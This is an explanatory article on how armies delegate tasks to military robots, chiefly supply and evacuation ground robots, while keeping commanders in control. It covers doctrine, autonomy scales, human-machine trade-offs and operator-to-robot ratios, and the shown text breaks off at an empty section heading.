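# Delegating tasks to military robots while keeping commanders in control

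## Command, control and delegation: the background

A military robot is an uncrewed vehicle, aircraft or vessel, armed or unarmed, that can act to some degree without constant steering. Armed forces use robots to carry supplies, fetch the wounded, clear routes, keep watch and fight. Delegating to a robot means giving it a task and some of the decisions involved, while a person remains responsible for the result. That person must also stay in control of the robot, which is difficult when nobody is steering it.

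A supply robot might carry water, batteries and ammunition from a company's rear position to a platoon two kilometres forward. At six kilometres an hour, the trip takes twenty minutes. In that time the platoon may pull back, a mortar section may need to fire across the track, or an ambulance may come down it the other way. The robot travels alone so that the company commander does not have to steer it, but she still has to be able to keep it off ground where it would endanger someone, find out where it is and whether it is moving, change its destination, and stop it. She also has to decide beforehand what it will do if the radio fails, because nobody will be able to give it new instructions then.

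Ukrainian forces made a longer trip of this kind in October 2026. Militarnyi, in *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), reported it as the first autonomous supply run by the Lava regiment, a National Guard unit in the Kharkiv sector. *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026), on the news site h.ua, reports that the robot drove 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route by itself and an operator steered it for the other 1.4 kilometres. It adds that another robot had driven the route first and scanned it with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot followed this model while its cameras picked out the road, verges and obstacles. The operator could correct its path or set its speed on particular stretches.

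The 93 percent figure comes from one route that the unit had mapped in advance. Even there, the operator took over at dense vegetation, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which drew on an interview with the battalion's commander, Andrii Kopach. Because of rough terrain and barriers, the software can so far manage, on average, only 20 to 30 percent of typical routes.

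### What the terms mean

Soldiers tend to say "command and control" as a single phrase, and the U.S. Army's doctrine, *Mission Command* (2019), treats the pair as a single activity, the exercise of authority and direction over a commander's forces. Australian doctrine separates the two, which helps when a commander's subordinate is a machine. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines command as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". Its five elements are responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is authority over "part of the activities of subordinate organisations", and it includes responsibility for carrying out orders. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a study of how soldiers and robots work together, uses these passages to distinguish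 leadership, as part of command, from execution, as part of control.

In the supply case, command is deciding that the platoon gets its ammunition tonight, that a robot will carry it, and that losing the robot is an acceptable risk. Control is keeping the robot on the right track, noticing that it has stopped, and sending it round an obstacle.

In the Australian Defence Force's account, control works through direction and feedback: the commander issues orders, compares them with the reports that come back, and adjusts. Communication need not be constant. A submarine normally gets infrequent direction and sends infrequent feedback, while an amphibious landing under fire needs continuous communication. Armies and navies have long controlled forces that they could not talk to for hours or days. But a submarine has a captain, who is subject to authority because he or she understands an order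 and answers for disobeying it. A robot cannot answer for anything, so control over it has to be the practical ability to determine what it does, either through what people set beforehand or by stepping in while it acts.

Both armies state that when people delegate to other people, a commander can hand over authority but not responsibility. The U.S. Army adds that subordinates are accountable to the commander for how they use the authority they receive, and that commanders should identify the decisions they must keep for themselves. A robot cannot be accountable as a human subordinate is, so all of the accountability stays with people. The Australian Defence Force holds commanders accountable for what happens on their watch, regardless of their personal knowledge or fault. It also makes "power and ability" a precondition of responsibility, since nobody can reasonably answer for what they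 had no means to affect. A commander who answers for a robot therefore needs some real means of influencing it.

The commander sets the mission and answers for its results. The operator supervises or steers the robot on the commander's behalf, and in a small unit one person may do both jobs. The operator is commonly said to be "in the loop" if the robot waits for approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if it acts unless the operator steps in. Suppose the supply robot reaches a washed-out culvert. With an operator in the loop, it stops, sends a picture and waits for permission to try the field on the left. With an operator on the loop, it turns into the field, and the operator can call it back. The difference is clearest when the operator is busy, because a robot that needs approval then sits in the open, while one that doesn't drives on with nobody checking its choice.

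Armies define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. In a draft strategy for robotic and autonomous systems, the U.S. Army (2016) described a person as in the loop if they make the final decision, as with lethal systems, and on the loop if they can intervene, as with automated vehicles. In the Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022), a person who monitors and intervenes is in the loop, and one who supervises and sets tasks is on the loop. For the most independent machines, the person only starts the loop. An assurance that a robot will always have "a human in the loop" can therefore mean different things in the two armies. Finer scales of autonomy are meant to be more precise than these two phrases.

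Long before they had robots, armies argued over how much a commander should decide for subordinates. Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and subordinates choose how. The approach grew out of Prussian reforms after Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, promoted it under the name *Auftragstaktik*, and the German drill regulation of 1888 codified it. Moltke thought that no plan reliably survives the first encounter with the enemy's main force and that officers on the spot have to make the tactical decisions. He called the advantage that a commander hopes to gain by constantly intervening "largely illusory". Instead of detailed orders, commanders give their intent, a short statement of the mission's purpose, method and desired end. Subordinates' freedom is limited by, among other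 things, the law of armed conflict and any constraints the commander adds. The Australian Defence Force calls it "not unrestricted freedom" and tells commanders to keep checking and adapting after they have given the order. An essay published by The Forge, an Australian defence site, criticises Australia for adopting only part of the German idea, because a German subordinate may also ask for more time or resources, or set guidance aside when it no longer fits the situation. It is harder to say whether any of this applies to machines, because mission command was developed for trained people who can argue back.

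### Why armies want robots that need less steering

The U.S. Army's draft strategy of 30 September 2016 shows what one large army hoped for before the present wave of robots. It defined autonomy as "the level of independence that humans grant a system" for a given task in a stated environment. At the time, most American ground and air robots were somewhere between remotely steered and partially autonomous. The plan ran to 2040. It began with supply trucks that follow a crewed lead vehicle, followed by fully automated convoys and uncrewed combat vehicles in the 2020s and robots working throughout the force in the 2030s.

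Armies delegate tasks to robots largely to save labour. Remote control only moves the driver from the cab to a screen, so twenty supply robots with one driver each still need twenty drivers on every shift. The U.S. Army expected greater autonomy to reduce the number of soldiers needed to control robots, and it wanted common software so that one soldier could run several with one controller. The Australian Army, a small force, wants more combat power without a matching growth in personnel. Even where the crew stays the same size, autonomy can free it for more useful work than steering. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that the crew on the Ukrainian run was free to watch for mines and Russian drones.

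Another motive for delegation is reach. A remotely controlled robot can go only as far as its signal allows, and an enemy can shorten that distance by jamming. The American planners of 2016 expected autonomous machines to stay out longer and work deeper. They also worried about dense cities, where communications would be "stretched to the breaking point", and about enemies who could jam, spoof or hack the links. Hepworth and colleagues likewise note that interference can break any design that relies on a continuous, high-capacity connection, whereas a robot with authority to decide locally can carry on. The Australian Army expects autonomous systems to reduce the load on military networks eventually but to increase it in the shorter term. Jamming also makes it hard to combine autonomy with control, because the loss of signal that makes autonomy attractive also prevents the operator from monitoring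 the robot or stopping it.

One argument for delegating decisions to robots is that people take too long to make them. The U.S. Army named the increasing speed of adversaries' actions among its main challenges, and it singled out certain defensive missions in which the pace and quantity of information might overwhelm human decision-making. The argument is persuasive for tasks like stopping incoming missiles. It is much weaker for a supply robot, because waiting two minutes for an operator to approve a detour usually does no harm beyond the delay. Speed is therefore a reason to delegate particular decisions, but not to give every robot the same freedom of action.

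Armies also want to keep soldiers out of first contact with the enemy. In the U.S. Army's vision of the 2030s, machines go first along the most dangerous approaches and meet the enemy "without costing commanders valuable Soldiers". Ukraine already does this to some extent, mostly by using robots for transport. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His side lost six ground robots trying to reach him before a seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. No commander could have accepted losing that many rescue teams. The case supports using robots more than it supports making them autonomous, since a remotely controlled robot protects its driver just as well for as long as the signal holds.

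Ten years after the draft strategy, American progress is uneven. The Army wound down its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme over cost and doubts that an expensive vehicle could survive cheap armed drones. On 27 February 2026 it activated the Capability Program Executive for Mission Autonomy, a new office at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that the office's head, Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs, found units still running their robots one-to-one, without a network or common control, and having to make the pieces work together themselves. Gibbs wants a unit to be able to task a formation of robots "much like they do a manned formation", with software that turns the commander's intent into plans and revises them as the enemy moves. For supply, the office is working on three stages: trucks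 that deliver pallets, vehicles that distribute the loads, and machines that cover the last tactical mile to the front line, the two-kilometre trip in the opening example.

A member of Gibbs's audience who had worked on Army robotics for years asked whether this was "just another reset". Mike Rose, the office's chief technology officer, thinks the technology is largely developed and the remaining problem is getting it into units. Kopach's figure of 20 to 30 percent of typical routes suggests that a good part of the technical problem remains for ground vehicles in rough terrain.

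### The means of control, and why unarmed robots need them

Commanders have three main ways to control a robot that acts on its own: movement limits, status reports, and the power to take over or shut it down. A movement limit is a boundary of place, route or time that a person sets and the robot may not cross without permission. In a status report, the robot gives its position, condition, activity or plans. A person can also take over by steering the robot directly, or shut it down by ending its activity and putting it in a safe state. Status reports and remote intervention need a working communications link, but a movement limit stored in the robot works without one as long as the robot still knows where it is.

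Most of the ground robots now working in Ukraine do jobs other than fighting, although public argument about control has centred on autonomous weapons. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, Bidochko reports, about 95 percent of ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. Ukraine's ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026, and over 25,000 in August alone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) covers a similar range of work, including resupply, casualty evacuation, surveillance and robotic sentries as well as target-finding and attack.

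An unarmed robot can still run over a sleeping soldier, block the only track out of a position, or leave a trail that leads the enemy to the people it supplies. It may also carry a passenger. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, Ukrainian commanders sent a ground robot to collect a wounded soldier because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. Bidochko reports that the trip was about 12 kilometres each way and took 12 hours. During the mission a drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived.

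## What it means for a robot to be more or less autonomous

The U.S. Army defines autonomy as a "level of independence," but the definition doesn't specify how to measure that level. Researchers have proposed scales for almost fifty years. Most suit some machines but give strange results for others, such as landmines, homing missiles, or a truck that drives itself well on one road and badly on the next.

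### The ten-step scale

The best-known scale comes from work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people on the surface could search for objects and recover them with a remote vehicle while a computer did part of the work. At step 1 of their scale the person makes every decision, and at step 10 the computer makes them all. The steps in the upper half differ mainly in whether the computer has to ask the person, or tell them anything:

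- Step 5: the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Step 6: the computer announces its choice and leaves the person time to stop it.
- Step 7: the computer acts, and must then tell the person what it did.
- Step 8: the computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
- Step 10: the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

At step 5, the supply robot at the washed-out culvert sends a picture and waits. At step 6, it announces that it will turn into the field in thirty seconds unless the operator objects. At step 7, it turns and reports the detour. The operator is in the loop at step 5 and on the loop at step 6. He is also on the loop at step 7 if he can still call the robot back. Designers still use these middle steps. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), a study of software assistants in cars, distinguishes functions that need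 the user's approval, functions that the user can veto, and functions that the car performs on its own. It lists features of a function that may affect the choice, including safety risk, urgency and how often the function repeats.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale works badly for a landmine because it was meant to describe how a person and a computer share decisions, and a mine involves hardly any decisions. Once soldiers have laid a pressure mine, it needs no approval to explode and sends no reports, which puts it at step 10. Yet all it does is explode when enough weight sets off the fuze, regardless of who is standing there.

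A more practical difficulty is that the scale gives one number to a robot that does several things at once. Suppose a scout vehicle drives itself and flags possible targets but may not fire its gun. Its driving belongs around step 7 and its gun at step 1. An average of the two would hide the fact that matters most to the commander, which is that the vehicle may not fire. Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, also objects that the scale has only one dimension, from human control to computer automation, so it cannot describe a machine with a great deal of both.

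### Grading each function separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later split the scale up by dividing the work of any system into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The scout's two jobs would therefore get eight grades, one for each function in each job.

| Function | Driving to a ridge | Dealing with possible targets |
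|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: scans the ground ahead by itself | High: sweeps its cameras over the valley by itself |
| Analysing | High: sorts the ground into passable and impassable | Medium: flags shapes that may be vehicles, and a person checks them |
| Deciding | Medium: picks a path inside a corridor and asks before leaving it | None: a person decides what is a target and what to do about it |
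| Acting | High: steers and brakes | None: only a person can fire the gun |

The commander can see from the table that she needs someone free to check the flagged shapes, and that nobody has to watch the steering. She can also change one grade without changing the others, for example by letting the scout leave its corridor without approval.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment on a simulated control task, which suggests that the effects of automation depend on which function is automated. Operators benefited most when the machine carried out actions, but only while everything worked. When the automation failed, operators who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice between options lowered operators' workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but raised performance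 only slightly. Performance was markedly worse when person and computer drew up the options together than when either did so alone, so an intermediate level of automation is not always a safe compromise.

Such results may not carry over to the field. Automation researchers Jamieson and Skraaning accept that these models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They call for less research in constrained, artificial situations and more on the problems facing designers of real systems. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. The table is therefore a better record of what the commander has delegated than a guide to how well the crew will manage.

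It also omits how hard the task is. A scout robot that steers itself across a parade ground would get the same "high" rating for driving as one that steers itself through a ruined town.

### Adding the mission and the surroundings

In 2003 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, brought together engineers from the armed services and other agencies to agree on how to measure the autonomy of unmanned systems. Their first customer was the Army's Future Combat Systems programme. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004) defined autonomy as a machine's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act in order to achieve the goals its operators assign. A robot can be autonomous in this sense without choosing its own goals.

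In 2007, NIST published a second volume that rates a machine on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment, and its independence from people. The group used a washing machine to show why all three are needed. It runs a whole cycle without help, but people wouldn't call it highly autonomous because its job is simple and nothing in the drum requires a decision.

A provisional table scores each axis from 0 to 10. On the independence axis, 0 is remote control. In the lowest band above 0, a person sets the waypoints and spends 66 to 95 percent of the time on the robot. In the middle band, the person approves decisions and spends 36 to 65 percent of the time on it. In the high band, the person sets strategic goals and spends 6 to 35 percent. At 10, the percentage approaches zero.

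The same robot can rank near the top of this scale on one route and near the bottom on another. On the Lava regiment's 20-kilometre supply run in Ukraine, an operator steered the robot for 1.4 kilometres, or 7 percent of the distance, which falls in the high band. On typical routes, where the ground is rougher and unmapped, the software can drive only 20 to 30 percent of the way. The operator has to steer the other 70 to 80 percent, which puts the robot in the lowest band above remote control. These figures use distance as a rough substitute for the operator's time, and they overstate the robot's autonomy because an operator is also busy when watching and correcting it.

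To measure the difficulty of the environment, the group proposed dividing the number of moves open to the robot by the number of correct moves, meaning those that would serve its mission. In a vast, flat, harmless field, every move is correct, so the result is 1. If only one move in twenty is correct, the result is 20, and if none is, it is infinite. Because a railway line and a tunnel through rubble can both score 1, the group added a separate measure of how hard the correct move is to carry out. On this measure, for instance, a bridge only 5 percent wider than the vehicle is "highly restrictive".

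A self-driving truck on an empty road has an easy environment by this measure, and it can hold its lane for hours without help. In a crowded town at midday, vans block the lane, people step off the pavement, and the few correct moves change from one second to the next. If the truck then has to call its operator at every junction, it is less independent because its surroundings are less simple, although the truck itself hasn't changed. The Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for road vehicles partly accounts for this. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) describes the scale as having six levels, from 0 for no autonomy to 5 for full autonomy in any driving environment. A truck that needs no help on empty roads but struggles in towns cannot be at level 5.

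The three axes also give a more sensible result for the landmine. It scores 10 for independence and 0 for its mission, since 0 on that axis means "simplest, binary tasks". Its environment is harder to rate because the rating depends on an honest description of the mission. Any field is easy if the mine only has to explode under anything heavy enough, but if it has to stop enemy soldiers and spare farmers, the field is extremely difficult and the mine has no means of coping with it.

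NIST's group could not fully separate a mission's complexity from the environment's, and it had no agreed way to weight the scores. It asked whether an ant and a robot that both work without help have the same level of autonomy, and concluded that the number might be the same but the contexts "totally different". Adding up the scores for mission, environment and independence causes a similar problem. A total of 15 could describe a middling robot (5, 5, 5), one that does a simple job almost alone (2, 5, 8), or one that does a complicated job on easy ground (7, 2, 6). Most of the group considered a single total too crude to be informative. The group also renamed its central idea from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

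### The case against levels

Five years later, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy altogether. The board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, did not object to Sheridan's original work, which it saw as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment. But the armed services had turned the levels into a development plan, in which engineers would build a vehicle at one level and then move up to the next.

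The board thought that describing autonomy in levels misrepresents how robots work. A robot on a mission performs many functions at once, some controlled by software and some by a person, so it can be at several levels simultaneously. The division also changes during the mission. Development plans based on levels direct money towards the computer and away from the displays and tools that let people check what it is doing. The resulting machines are brittle, and the services need extra people to compensate. The board also believed that talk of rising levels adds to fears of machines that no one can control. It argued that people supervise all such systems to some degree, and that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

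The board proposed examining each design from three angles instead of using levels. Designers first ask whose decisions the software will take over: the driver's, the mission commander's, or those of the section leader who plans for several vehicles. They then go through the mission from start to finish, because the best division of work may change along the way. For example, a supply robot's software might plan the route and drive most of it, while a soldier guides the robot through the last fifty metres between sleeping comrades.

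Finally, designers look for harm that more autonomy in one place may do elsewhere. The board named five balances that a design has to strike:

- performing well in expected conditions and coping with surprises
- following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer fits
- concentrating decisions in one place and spreading them out
- seeing local detail and seeing the whole battlefield
- serving short-term and long-term goals

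The board's examples came mostly from American drones. The services had planned for 20 continuous drone patrols and then asked for 85. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. The extra data from the Predator required 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of that data reached soldiers on foot. The board thought that letting the Predator take off and land by itself could save 30 percent of its operating costs.

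The board was right about single scores for whole vehicles, as the scout shows. Its own framework is less useful to a commander in the field, because it gives designers a list of questions but gives her no quick way to describe what a particular robot is allowed to do on a given mission. Engineers have also kept using levels. *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for coordinating teams of robots, lets the operator change the autonomy level of one robot or the whole team during a mission. At the mission level, robots choose their own objectives and exchange plans to avoid conflicts. At the task level, the operator can disable certain actions or send a robot to an exact position. This is close to how the board thought Sheridan meant levels to be used. Levels do little harm when they apply to one function at one moment and someone has written down what each level means. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*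 (2026) similarly says that anyone who calls a weapon autonomous should identify the level of autonomy and spell out its limits.

### Bounded autonomy

Some researchers reject degrees of autonomy for a different reason. David Kaber, an engineer who studies automation, argued in 2018 that a machine is autonomous only if it can keep functioning in its surroundings, work without help, and govern itself, which includes setting its own goals and working out a strategy. He classed a machine that lacks any of these abilities as automated, and considered "semi-autonomous" a misnomer. By this standard, he found no autonomous machines outside known and unchanging environments.

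In *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), Schraagen accepts the three tests but treats them as matters of degree. He borrows the idea from Herbert Simon, who argued that people reason with simplified models of the world, so their rationality is real but bounded. A robot also acts on a simplified model, and its ability to keep functioning, work alone and govern itself is very small compared with the variety of situations the real world could present. One therefore asks in what surroundings, for how long and within what limits a robot is autonomous, rather than whether it is autonomous.

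On the empty road, the truck can drive for hours and choose its own speed, though not its destination. It cannot handle driving in town if it can only detect other road users and not tell what they intend to do. Schraagen gives the example of a cyclist who comes fast from the left and avoids eye contact. A human driver waits, even with the right of way. If the cyclist looks up and slows down, the driver may go ahead or wave the cyclist through.

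Schraagen also distinguishes "platform autonomy", which is what a machine does by itself after launch, from "mission autonomy", which concerns what it should do and within what constraints. People make the mission decisions, often hundreds of them working over months. The distinction is useful for a homing missile, which tracks its target and corrects its course without help after launch. This takes far more sensing and calculation than a mine performs, but a person has picked the target. A loitering munition such as the Harpy instead circles over an area, looks for a class of target such as enemy radars, and dives on one that fits. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz see an important divide between a weapon sent at a particular target and one sent to look for a type of target. Schraagen calls the divide superficial, because people program the target's characteristics in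 both cases.

That argument is too broad, because it would also put a landmine under as much human control as a missile, since designers chose the weight that sets off the mine. The person who fires a missile knows what it is meant to hit. The person who launches a loitering munition knows the type of target and the area, and the person who lays a mine knows only the place and the trigger weight. These are differences of degree, as Schraagen maintains, but they are large. Hepworth and colleagues note that there is still no agreed test for a "fully autonomous" weapon, and these differences help to explain why.

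### Automation, intelligence and lack of supervision

People often use "autonomous" when they mean automated, intelligent or unsupervised. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) separates autonomy from automation with the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner. Any vacuum cleaner sucks up dust automatically, but the robotic one is also autonomous because it takes over the owner's decisions about when and where to clean. In the supply robot, holding a steady six kilometres an hour is automation, and finding a way round the culvert is autonomy. The boundary is blurred, and the paper places pure automation at one end of a sliding scale. A practical test is to ask what the machine can choose between. The mine has nothing to choose between, so it is automatic and hardly autonomous.

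Autonomy is separate from intelligence, because a machine can have wide freedom of action with very simple software. Ships' close-in guns such as the Phalanx date from the 1970s and use no AI. Once a person has switched them on, they search for, track and fire at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits that the operators have set, including a friendly aircraft. As Schraagen points out, AI that could tell friend from foe would make the guns more intelligent without making them much more autonomous. The scout's target-finding software, by contrast, may recognise a camouflaged vehicle better than any soldier but is only allowed to flag it. Some writers do want to include intelligence in the definition. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* contrasts those who reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that can understand "higher-level intent and direction" with others who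 require only that nobody is directly steering. The narrower usage makes it harder to describe the Phalanx, which fires by itself without understanding anything.

A robot can be autonomous while a person supervises it. NIST's 2004 definition covers a robot that receives its mission from a person and accomplishes it "with or without" further contact. A supply robot that finds its own way round a culvert is just as autonomous when its operator is watching the screen as when the operator is asleep. Cutting the radio link to a remotely steered robot removes the supervision but adds no autonomy, because the robot is no better at finding its way than before.

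## Does more freedom for the robot mean less control?

A supply robot that finds its own way round a culvert needs less steering from its operator, but the commander may wonder how much control she still has over it. Hepworth and colleagues see an "inherent conflict" between control and autonomy. They find the same conflict among people, because close control leaves subordinate commanders less room to act. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a "conundrum of control" in which an autonomous machine controls its own actions, yet its operator is supposed to keep ultimate control.

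### The argument for a trade-off

The belief that freedom costs control rests on three premises:

1. Freedom of action means that the robot decides some things without asking.
2. Control means that a person can change what the robot does before it matters.
3. If the robot decides without asking, nobody can change the decision beforehand.

If all three premises are true, the commander loses some control with every decision she hands over. Premise 1 only restates what freedom of action means, so the dispute is about the other two.

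Premise 2 leaves out the control that people exercise in advance. A commander who draws a boundary round a minefield before the robot sets off has settled one thing about its behaviour, even if she isn't watching when it gets there. The Defense Science Board described the software of autonomous systems as embodying "the designed limits on the actions and decisions delegated to the computer". Testing also gives control in advance. If a unit has driven its robot up to fifty blocked culverts and seen what it does, the commander knows roughly what to expect when she sends it out. Hepworth and colleagues list four things that definitions of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, tend to require. Only one concerns stepping in while the machine acts, which is a way to intervene with enough time to use it. The others are trained and well-informed operators,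 a design that testing has shown to be reliable, and clear accountability.

However, control in advance covers only what somebody foresaw. Suppose the commander allows the robot to use the track past the mortar pit, and ten minutes later an ambulance needs the same track. The robot is obeying its orders but blocking the ambulance. Unless those orders already covered ambulances, somebody now has to contact the robot.

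Premise 3 wrongly equates the moment when the robot decides with the moment when the decision matters. If the robot turns into a field without asking, the operator may notice ten seconds later and call it back, leaving only some wheel tracks, but he cannot call back a shell. How much control the commander gives up therefore depends on how long the decision takes to have an effect that nobody can undo, and on how long a person needs to notice and step in. If the operator needs thirty seconds, she gives up very little when any harm is three minutes away, but when it is two seconds away she gives up all control over that decision except what she set beforehand. Barnes and colleagues describe a missile defence arrangement based on this comparison, in which the operator can override the system until a critical time limit, after which it fires automatically.

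Another objection to the trade-off is that a robot that steers itself reliably may give the commander more control over results than one an operator steers badly. Suppose a commander wants ammunition delivered to a platoon. If a robot steered by hand over a poor radio link delivers six loads out of ten, and a self-steering robot delivers nine, the self-steering robot does what she wanted more often.

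That is a good reason to prefer the second robot, but a reliable robot is not necessarily under the commander's control. If the platoon pulls back and she sends a new destination, a robot under her control goes there, while one that nobody can redirect still takes nine loads out of ten to the trench the platoon has left. To control results, she needs a robot that carries out orders well and also accepts new ones.

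The argument therefore holds fully only for decisions whose circumstances nobody foresaw and whose effects nobody can reverse in time. Firing at a target the robot picked itself can easily be such a decision, while choosing a path across an empty field usually isn't.

### High automation with high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that good design can increase automation and human control together. He replaces the single line from human to computer with a square, in which automation increases from left to right and human control from bottom to top. One of his examples is a device that gives morphine to hospital patients, for which he compares four designs:

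| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents another for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes a trigger, software works out a safe dose from sensors and medical data, and a control centre monitors hundreds of devices |
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine picks the doses from sensors, activity and the time of day |

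In the top right design, the computer does far more than in a simple drip, but the patient still decides when to ask for relief and the hospital can deal with failures. A supply robot can improve in the same way. If engineers give it software to avoid obstacles and give the operator a map that shows the robot and lets him redraw its route, he steers less and has more influence over where it goes.

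Shneiderman also warns of two extremes. With excessive automation, people cannot correct the machine. His example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of an automatic flight-control system that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Excessive human control lets people make fatal mistakes, so jet aircraft have an interlock that blocks reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. The pilot has fewer options but is less likely to lose the aircraft. A later overview, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), keeps the square and calls the two extremes over-automation and over-control.

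The scheme shows that more freedom for the robot need not mean less human control, but Shneiderman allows large exceptions. He puts airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons in the corner with high automation and low human control, because people have no time to intervene. Some of his examples of high automation with high control are also easy cases. Choosing a floor gives a lift passenger all the control he needs, because a lift shaft is predictable, and a camera that focuses on the wrong thing only spoils a photograph. Driving supplies to a platoon under fire is closer to the complex, poorly understood tasks in changing surroundings that Shneiderman places at the "research frontier".

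HFES's *Book Review* (2022), a mostly admiring review of Shneiderman's later book for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes the aim as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. On that reading, designers can automate too much, and they have to find the point where supervision begins to suffer. They also can't look up a robot's place on the square, because Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work.

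In *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Gloria Andrada doubts that doing more with a machine always extends a person's abilities. She argues that in many cases people hand the ability over to the computer and lose some of their own flexibility. She points to evidence that satellite navigation can harm people's sense of direction. An operator whose robot picks every route may likewise be out of practice when he has to steer it through a wood. Shneiderman accepts that such loss of skill is an unsolved problem, as is the difficulty of staying alert when there is little to do.

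Declining operator alertness is the strongest reason to doubt that a robot can have more freedom without its commander losing control. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that operators pay less attention as automation increases and then find it harder to take manual control in an emergency. It also cites Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who reached a similar conclusion about autonomous systems in 2017. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of failures of AI programs that write software, also notes that long periods of reliable operation weaken the monitoring that late detection depends on. An operator with a good map and a working stop button may therefore fail to use them when needed because his attention is elsewhere.

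### How many robots one person can run

Part of the trade-off can be measured, because an operator has limited attention to divide among his robots. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines two measures of how much attention a robot needs. Neglect time (NT) is the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is the expected time the person must then spend on the robot to bring it back to peak performance.

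Suppose that all the robots are alike and work independently. While one of them runs unattended for NT, the operator can visit others for IT each, so he can fit in NT/IT visits before the first robot needs him again. Adding that first robot gives the largest number he can run:

N = NT/IT + 1

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave this number its usual name, "fan-out", and worked out a closely related equation for it.

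If a supply robot can go four minutes unattended and then needs one minute of attention, the formula gives 4/1 + 1 = 5 robots per operator. The operator spends the first minute on robot A, the second on B, and so on to E, then returns to A just as its four minutes run out. Twenty such robots would need four operators on each shift instead of twenty drivers. If the operator has to steer continuously, neglect time is almost zero and he can run only one robot.

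Neglect time depends on the ground as well as the robot. Crandall and colleagues expected a robot to tolerate less neglect in a world with more clutter and more branching paths, because there is more to be uncertain about. Difficult ground can also lengthen each visit. With invented but plausible figures, the same supply robot might give these results:

| Ground | Neglect time | Interaction time | Robots per operator |
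|---|---|---|---|
| Good track | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 |
| Broken track | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 3 |
| Rubble | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1 (1.5, rounded down) |

An operator who sets out with five robots on a good track will therefore have too many when they reach the broken track. If the commander raises the threshold for acceptable performance, the operator has to return to each robot sooner, so he can run fewer of them.

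For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose the operator adds a scout robot that can go only two minutes unattended. If every visit takes a minute, he can attend to only two other robots before the scout needs him again. The largest team that passes this test shrinks from five robots to three, although the supply robots work as well as before.

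Early field trials show how easily such figures mislead. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) summarises a workshop at which Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory reported on 600 kilometres of runs by experimental ground vehicles. The vehicles drove themselves about 88 percent of the time, and operators' interventions lasted one to three minutes. If operators could have ignored the vehicles for the whole 88 percent, the formula would give 88/12 + 1, or about eight vehicles per operator.

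Other speakers at the workshop described very different ratios of operators to robots. In a field test in Afghanistan, soldiers on foot needed at least two people for each robot, one to control it and one to watch their surroundings. A team sending robots into abandoned mines used nine operators for one machine. These were different robots doing different jobs, but the calculation is also flawed, because the 88 percent is the time the vehicles drove themselves, and an operator may have had to watch them for much of it.

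### What waiting does to the number

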